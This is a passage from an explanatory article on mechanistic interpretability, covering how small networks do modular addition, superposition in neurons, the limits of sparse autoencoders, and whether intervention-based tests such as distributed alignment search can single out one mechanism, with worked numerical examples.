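The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The angle doubles because of the ReLU. When ReLU removes the negative half of a wave, the result is no longer a pure wave. It is a sum of waves that includes one at twice the original frequency:

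$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\cos\theta + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta + \dots$$

The write weights vary with $2\phi$, so over the whole circle the other terms cancel and only the $\cos 2\theta$ term survives.

Suppose there are just 12 neurons, with phases 30° apart, and the halfway point is at angle 0°. Their contributions to the correct answer's score are:

| Phase | Activation | Write weight for the correct answer | Contribution |
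|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° and −30° | 0.87 each | 0.5 | 0.43 each |
| 60° and −60° | 0.5 each | −0.5 | −0.25 each |
| The other seven | 0 | various | 0 |

The total is 1.37. Multiplying it by the spacing between phases (30°, or about 0.52 radians) gives 0.72, while the exact integral is 0.67. Yip and colleagues describe each neuron as computing the area of one rectangle under a curve, as people do when they approximate an integral by hand.

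Two of the active neurons lower the score of the correct answer. Removing them raises that score to 1.87, so an ablation on this input would suggest that they are harmful. On a different input, however, the neuron at 60° makes the largest positive contribution. Its job is to supply one rectangle in a sum that is correct only when the other rectangles are included, and neither its activation pattern nor its effect on one input shows this.

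#### Using a proof as a test

To test their account, Yip and colleagues used it to prove a limit on the layer's error. Running a network on every input is one way to check it, but this requires no understanding of how the network works. A correct explanation should make some of those runs unnecessary. Yip and colleagues therefore measure an explanation by how much computation it takes to prove a useful guarantee about the network using that explanation. Gross and colleagues had developed this standard on attention-only models that find the largest of several numbers.

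With this explanation, we can work out how far a sum of rectangles with these widths and heights can be from the true value of the integral, instead of checking all the pairs. This limit depends on the spacing of the phases and on how steep the curve can be, and calculating it takes time proportional to the number of weights. Yip and colleagues call their bounds non-vacuous, meaning that the possible error is smaller than the quantity the layer computes. They also found the same structure in another 150 transformers.

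A proof covers every input, so it guards against the problem Drori found in pruned circuits, where a circuit gives the right answers on test prompts but works differently from the model. However, a non-vacuous bound may still be loose, and these proofs are possible because the inputs are pairs of numbers from a small set. The integral also applies to the Pizza networks, so it does not explain how the neurons in Nanda and colleagues' Clock network produce their products of sines and cosines.

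### Beyond addition

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another is the set of ways to shuffle five cards, where one shuffle followed by another makes a third. Shuffles have no single position on a circle, so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm does not apply to them directly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, notes that Fourier transforms are elegant but specific to modular addition.

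It proposes a more general algorithm, which *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises as treating each element as a linear operation and composing the operations. A rotation by angle $\theta$, for instance, is the matrix

$$R(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $R(wa)$ by $R(wb)$ gives $R(w(a+b))$, and the entries of the product are the two trigonometric formulas that the Clock uses. Matrices can also represent shuffles, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On this account, networks trained on addition and networks trained on shuffles use versions of the same method.

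Researchers disagree about how much trained networks have in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that earlier work had found no similarities across group tasks. Even on modular addition, one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer, and different training settings led to different circuits. The paper proposes a single algorithm at a more abstract level. Both views could be right, since two networks can share a general strategy and still use their neurons differently. Editing a neuron requires the more specific description of how its network uses it.

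### What is present and what is used

In several of these networks, the activations or embeddings contain clear structure that contributes little to the answers. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the embedding has six prominent frequencies, but later parts of the network use only five of them significantly. The embedding alone does not show that the sixth is unimportant.

In the fixed-attention network, each of the three main circles has a companion with twice the frequency. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the companions no longer play a significant role, because the main circles alone give 99.7% accuracy and the companions alone only 16.7%. Judging by geometry alone, the companions would seem to be there to correct the Pizza's weakness, since pairs that are nearly opposite on a main circle are close together on its companion. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the companions formed early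 in training, when they were useful, and that later training made them mostly redundant.

Yip and colleagues, however, say that their Pizza models use doubled frequencies to compensate for nearly opposite pairs, and that this makes the models' output scores look more like the Clock's than expected. The two findings may be compatible. The doubled frequencies could change many scores but few final answers, because the correct answer usually has the highest score even without them.

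The opposite can also happen, and a feature that matters a great deal can be nearly invisible in the activations. Suppose a network outputs $x + y$, where $x$ and $y$ are independent features, each present half the time. It has one neuron for each feature:

| | Neuron for $x$ | Neuron for $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation when the feature is present | 3 | 0.1 |
| Write weight | 1/3 | 10 |
| Effect on the output | 1 | 1 |
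| Share of the total variance in the activations | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The network relies equally on both features, but almost all the variation in its activations comes from $x$. A method that looks for the main patterns in the activations would find $x$ and might discard $y$ as noise. A sparse autoencoder could have the same problem, because it is trained to reproduce activations, and leaving $y$ out would barely increase its error. Penalties on large weights discourage a difference this large, but they do not make a feature's share of the variance match how much the network relies on it.

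### Do these cases apply to large models?

One objection is that language models differ from chips and calculators. Jonas and Kording accept many of the same differences between the chip and the brain, and most of these apply to artificial networks too. A small team designed the chip, whereas a network's weights come from training. A transistor has three terminals, but a neuron in a language model takes a vector with thousands of coordinates as input. The chip also reuses the same adder for every program, so labels that tied transistors to particular games were almost certain to fail. Trained networks, however, do sometimes have specialised units, as the ablations of tree units in image generators suggest.

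The chip study therefore gives no estimate of how often tuning curves or ablations mislead in neural networks. Jonas and Kording reply that a method that fails on a simple, fully accessible system is unlikely to succeed on a more complicated one. This is a good reason to ask for separate evidence that a method works on networks, but a method could fail on a chip because it relies on specialisation that only trained systems have.

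The addition networks are a better comparison, since they contain the same kinds of layers as language models and learned their weights by the same kind of training. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same Fourier method outside transformers, in a recurrent network, and confirms by changing the weights that the network's accuracy depends on those frequencies. But these networks learned one task with a neat mathematical solution. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) expects exact analysis to be challenging for other modular operations, because not all of them have a known algorithm. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that fully explaining how language models perform even modular addition remains difficult. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their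 analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for harder tasks.

Success on a toy network is weak evidence that a method will work on a large model. Failures carry over more easily, because some show that an inference is invalid in general. If two networks have the same circular embeddings but different algorithms, circular embeddings do not establish which algorithm a network uses, whatever its size. Language models also have complications that toy networks mostly avoid, such as polysemantic neurons. Even without those complications, almost two years passed after Nanda and colleagues published their account before researchers explained how the neurons in a closely related network, which also had 512, carry out one step of an addition.

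## Whether the neuron is the right unit and whether one mechanism can be singled out

The addition networks were convenient to study because most of their neurons work at a single frequency and researchers could try every possible input. In a language model, the concepts the network uses may not correspond to individual neurons, so even a complete account of one neuron could be hard to interpret. If researchers do find an account that passes their tests, a different one may pass them too.

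### Three features in two neurons

To see how superposition affects labels, suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, store three features. The features' directions in the plane of the two activations are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. For each feature, the first neuron's activation is the cosine of that feature's angle and the second neuron's is the sine.

| Feature present | First neuron | Second neuron |
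|---|---|---|
| A (0°) | 1 | 0 |
| B (120°) | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C (240°) | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron helps represent all three features, although a researcher would label it "A" because its top-activating examples all contain A. A later part of the network can read any of the features from the pair of activations by taking the dot product with that feature's direction and applying ReLU. If only B is present, the dot products for A, B and C are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ReLU leaves 0, 1 and 0. When each feature is present alone, setting the first neuron to zero lowers the reading for A from 1 to 0 and the readings for B and C from 1 to 0.75.

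The scheme works only if the features rarely occur together. When A and B are both present, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, the activations cancel and every reading is 0.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons stored two features at 45 and −45 degrees, both neurons would respond to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own unit. With superposition, such as three features in two neurons, no rotation can do this, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. A neuron can also look polysemantic because the person labelling it doesn't know the concept. If a unit tracked the entropy of a gas, its activation would rise both when the gas was heated and when it mixed with another gas, two events that might seem unrelated to someone who hadn't studied thermodynamics.

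### Computing with shared neurons

Neurons can share computations as well as storage. A text might have four features: being French, legal, a question, and a quotation. Each of four neurons takes three of these features as inputs, adds them, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, like the toy neuron $h$ with an extra input.

| Features present | $h_1$ (French, legal, question) | $h_2$ (French, legal, quotation) | $h_3$ (French, question, quotation) | $h_4$ (legal, question, quotation) |
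|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, legal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French, question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French, quotation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Legal, question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Legal, quotation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Question, quotation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the six pairs activates a different pair of neurons, so four neurons are enough to detect all six. For example, a later neuron can compute "French and legal" as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$. Again, this works only if few features are present at once. A French legal question sets $h_3$ and $h_4$ to 1, so the detector for quoted questions would fire by mistake.

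The top examples for $h_1$ are French legal texts, French questions and legal questions. "Any two of French, legal and question" describes its activations perfectly, but the layer detects particular pairs, which no neuron in it does alone. Ablating $h_1$ disables three of the six detectors.

In 2024, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni proposed models in which feed-forward layers and attention heads compute many small Boolean functions in superposition. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each function. The average neuron would contribute to 20 functions and compute only part of each.

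### Features of the activations and features of the model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could find all three directions in the first example, because its features don't have to be perpendicular. But researchers usually label these features, like neurons, by the inputs that activate them, and a standard SAE is trained only to reproduce a layer's activations with few features active at a time, without using the network's later weights. Apollo Research argues that methods like this are likely to find features of the activations, which describe patterns in the data, rather than features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. The argument also applies to single neurons.

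The simplest case in the post is a network with two inputs that always fall on a complicated curve. If the network treats the inputs as independent, the curve plays no part in its computation. The curve will still be visible in the activations, because they are only transformed inputs.

As another example, suppose each object is a blue square, a red square, a blue circle or a red circle, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE could represent each object with two active features, one for colour and one for shape, or with a single feature such as "blue square". Its training rewards the second option because fewer features are active. The four resulting features would all have accurate labels, but none would correspond to anything the later layers read. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, training would instead favour separate features, because they would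 need six active units while combined features would need nine. The SAE's choice does not depend on what the later layers do in either case.

The post also considers a layer that approximates $x^2$ by adding up ReLU neurons. Three neurons are enough to get the right answer at 0, 1, 2 and 3:

$$x^2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

The output depends on only one direction in the three-dimensional space of activations, (1, 2, 2). Raising the first activation by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Which direction matters is not apparent from the activations, and a method that looks for their main patterns will probably choose other directions. One reader pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations gives the right direction, since it equals the write weights. In a layer that computes thousands of such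 functions in shared neurons, the unused directions might even have convincing top-activating examples, because each would be loosely related to some task.

These are constructed cases, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it does. There is some evidence from trained networks. The networks that learned modular addition contained prominent frequencies that contributed little to their answers, and Apollo Research reports that the features an SAE finds depend heavily on its training dataset. One commenter thought the criticisms were good but did not justify the title, arguing that a layer's activations are a very good place to start because they contain all the information the model needs for its prediction. That is a fair defence of using activations to form hypotheses, but it doesn't help to decide which patterns in the activations the model uses.

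### Decomposing the weights

Some methods, such as transcoders and methods that train on several layers or on gradients, use more of the network. Apollo Research doubts that the basic version of any public technique handles all of its examples, and was trying the more radical approach of decomposing the weights. This approach tries to split the network's weights into parts that are as simple as possible, each of which would ideally be a circuit, instead of finding features first and connecting them into circuits later.

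In the example with coloured shapes, the weights that read colour and the weights that read shape would be separate parts, even if the activations fell into four distinct groups. A part made of weights also specifies what it reads and writes, so describing it would involve more than listing the inputs that activate it. This would address Sharkey and colleagues' complaint that SAEs don't describe the mechanisms themselves.

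The main obstacle is the number of weights. If the layer with 40,000 neurons reads from and writes to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions, it has 800 million weights but only 40,000 activations for each token. In the comments on the post, a researcher on the project called one training method they had tried brittle and painful to use, though other parts of their setup may have caused the difficulty.

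### The case for neurons

Superposition doesn't make neurons an arbitrary choice of unit. If someone rotated a transformer's residual stream and adjusted every weight that reads from it or writes to it, the model would compute the same thing, apart from some details of normalisation, so the coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything. This doesn't work for feed-forward neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. A complete account of how a feed-forward layer computes its output therefore has to include what happens at the neurons, even if the concepts involved are spread over many of them.

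*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "privileged bases hypothesis" for the claim that networks store information in individual neurons or separate groups of them. It notes that most of the evidence for this claim is indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with single neurons. There is also evidence against it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether the objects match in both pairs. Researchers found no groups of neurons that each represented one pair's relation, but when they rotated a layer's activations, they found directions that did.

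Neurons may still be good enough for finding the parts behind a particular behaviour, since Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of SAE features. The small size of a circuit doesn't show that each unit in it has a simple meaning.

### Many accounts of one small network

Even if researchers agree on the unit, the evidence may fit more than one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough that they could try nearly every explanation. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which logic gates (AND, OR and so on) the network combines to compute XOR and where in the network they are.

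They used two strategies. In the first, they tried every subnetwork, removed everything outside it, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each remaining neuron as a logic gate. A neuron can have several interpretations because its activation is a number and a gate's output is 0 or 1, so someone has to choose where to draw the line. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a + 0.5b)$:

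| $a$ | $b$ | Activation | Counts as 1 if above 0.25 | Counts as 1 if above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is an OR gate with the lower threshold and an AND gate with the higher one, and both descriptions fit its activations perfectly. Méloux and colleagues required each neuron's interpretation to be consistent with those of the neurons feeding it. They found 85 perfect circuits, which still had an average of 535.8 interpretations each.

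In the second strategy, the researchers started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They swapped these neurons' activations between inputs and checked whether the output always changed as the algorithm predicted. They tested two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in the network, including some for each. So even with interventions, the test did not single out one algorithm or one location in the network.

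As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The numbers fell when a network of fixed size had to compute several functions at once, but only up to four functions.

The circuit counts probably make the problem look worse than it is. Some circuits may differ only in parts that do very little, and a subnetwork that works alone is not necessarily what the full network uses, as Drori's pruned circuits showed. XOR also has only four input combinations, so rival explanations have few chances to make different predictions. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed every swap. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers, though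 they could not search the rest of the network.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations. Uniqueness matters more when deciding which neurons to edit, since two explanations may put the same step in different places. Choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments. The researchers suggest combining several kinds of evidence and using stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions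 need not establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

### When the map does the work

If concepts are spread over many neurons, researchers can't test an algorithm by swapping single activations. They first have to translate a layer's activations into new variables. The usual method, distributed alignment search, works like this:

1. Choose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether the first two objects match.
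2. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and apply an invertible map $\phi$ to the layer's activations in both runs.
3. Replace the part of $\phi(h_{\text{base}})$ that is supposed to hold the variable with the same part of $\phi(h_{\text{source}})$.
4. Undo the map, continue the base run, and check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.
5. Adjust $\phi$ to make the outputs agree as often as possible, and test it on new pairs of inputs.

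Even though it comes from interventions, a high success rate is not strong evidence if $\phi$ can be as complicated as necessary. Sutter and colleagues prove that some map then gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for its task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every possible output is reachable from each layer, that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit, and that it solves the task. Under these conditions, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can act much like a lookup table. The map itself can compute the answer the algorithm would give and select activations that produce it, regardless of how the network solves the task.

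Such maps can be learned in practice. The researchers used prompts in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's intermediate variable was the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched even language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its quality during training roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

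Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes the test somewhat informative again. But this assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results but say they cannot justify this formally. Another constraint is to test the map on different kinds of input. The nonlinear map failed when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training.

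Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend the approach. They grant that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that such a map can match to it, because a researcher can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they do not think every such algorithm explains the network. A good explanation should also predict new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by working out whether each pair matches, the child should be able to do the same with arrows. A map that works only for the inputs used to find it does not support such a prediction.

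They are also somewhat reassured that these maps are hard to find, writing that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That holds for only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the task with two pairs. For the other two, reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps. The argument from generalisation is stronger, and the failure on new names supports it.

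### Parasite features

Even linear maps can produce a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers the gender of a sentence's subject. Like the toy neuron with a write weight of 0, it has no outgoing weights, so it has no effect on the model's text. Suppose its activation is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Suppose also that another direction in the same layer sets the verb, which is "is" when the value along that direction is negative and "are" when it is positive.

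| | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The man", after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The swap uses a 45-degree rotation, which creates a new axis halfway between the two original ones. Copying the woman's value on this axis into the man's sentence adds 1 to both numbers, which pushes the verb direction above zero. The rotation has connected a direction that only distinguishes inputs to one that only affects outputs, which makes it look as if the model has a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. The researchers call the result a parasite feature and found one for this absurd rule in Pythia 1B.

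They also found a map for a rule that seemed plausible. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one from the units to the tens. Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation appeared to locate its "carry" variable. Swapping in the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps usually worked. But removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use them to add, but not proof, because later layers might have compensated for the loss.

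In an earlier dispute, Makelov and colleagues criticised swaps that work by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Wu and colleagues replied that this does not necessarily make an explanation wrong, and that the explanation can still be useful for prediction and control. Their reply is reasonable if the goal is to steer a model, but it is less helpful for learning how Llama normally adds.

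Stricter limits on the map may help but do not remove the problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector, which would rule out maps that greatly amplify a small difference. But rotations don't lengthen vectors either, and a rotation was enough to cause the problem in the example with the added neuron. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can produce parasite features more generally, although under stricter conditions than other linear maps require.

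Swapping the activations of single neurons avoids this error, because there is no map to connect unrelated directions. Swapping only the gender neuron's activation leaves the verb unchanged, which correctly shows that the neuron has no effect. But swapping one neuron at a time would miss features in superposition. If two neurons store three features, swapping just one neuron's activation cannot turn the pattern for A into the pattern for B.
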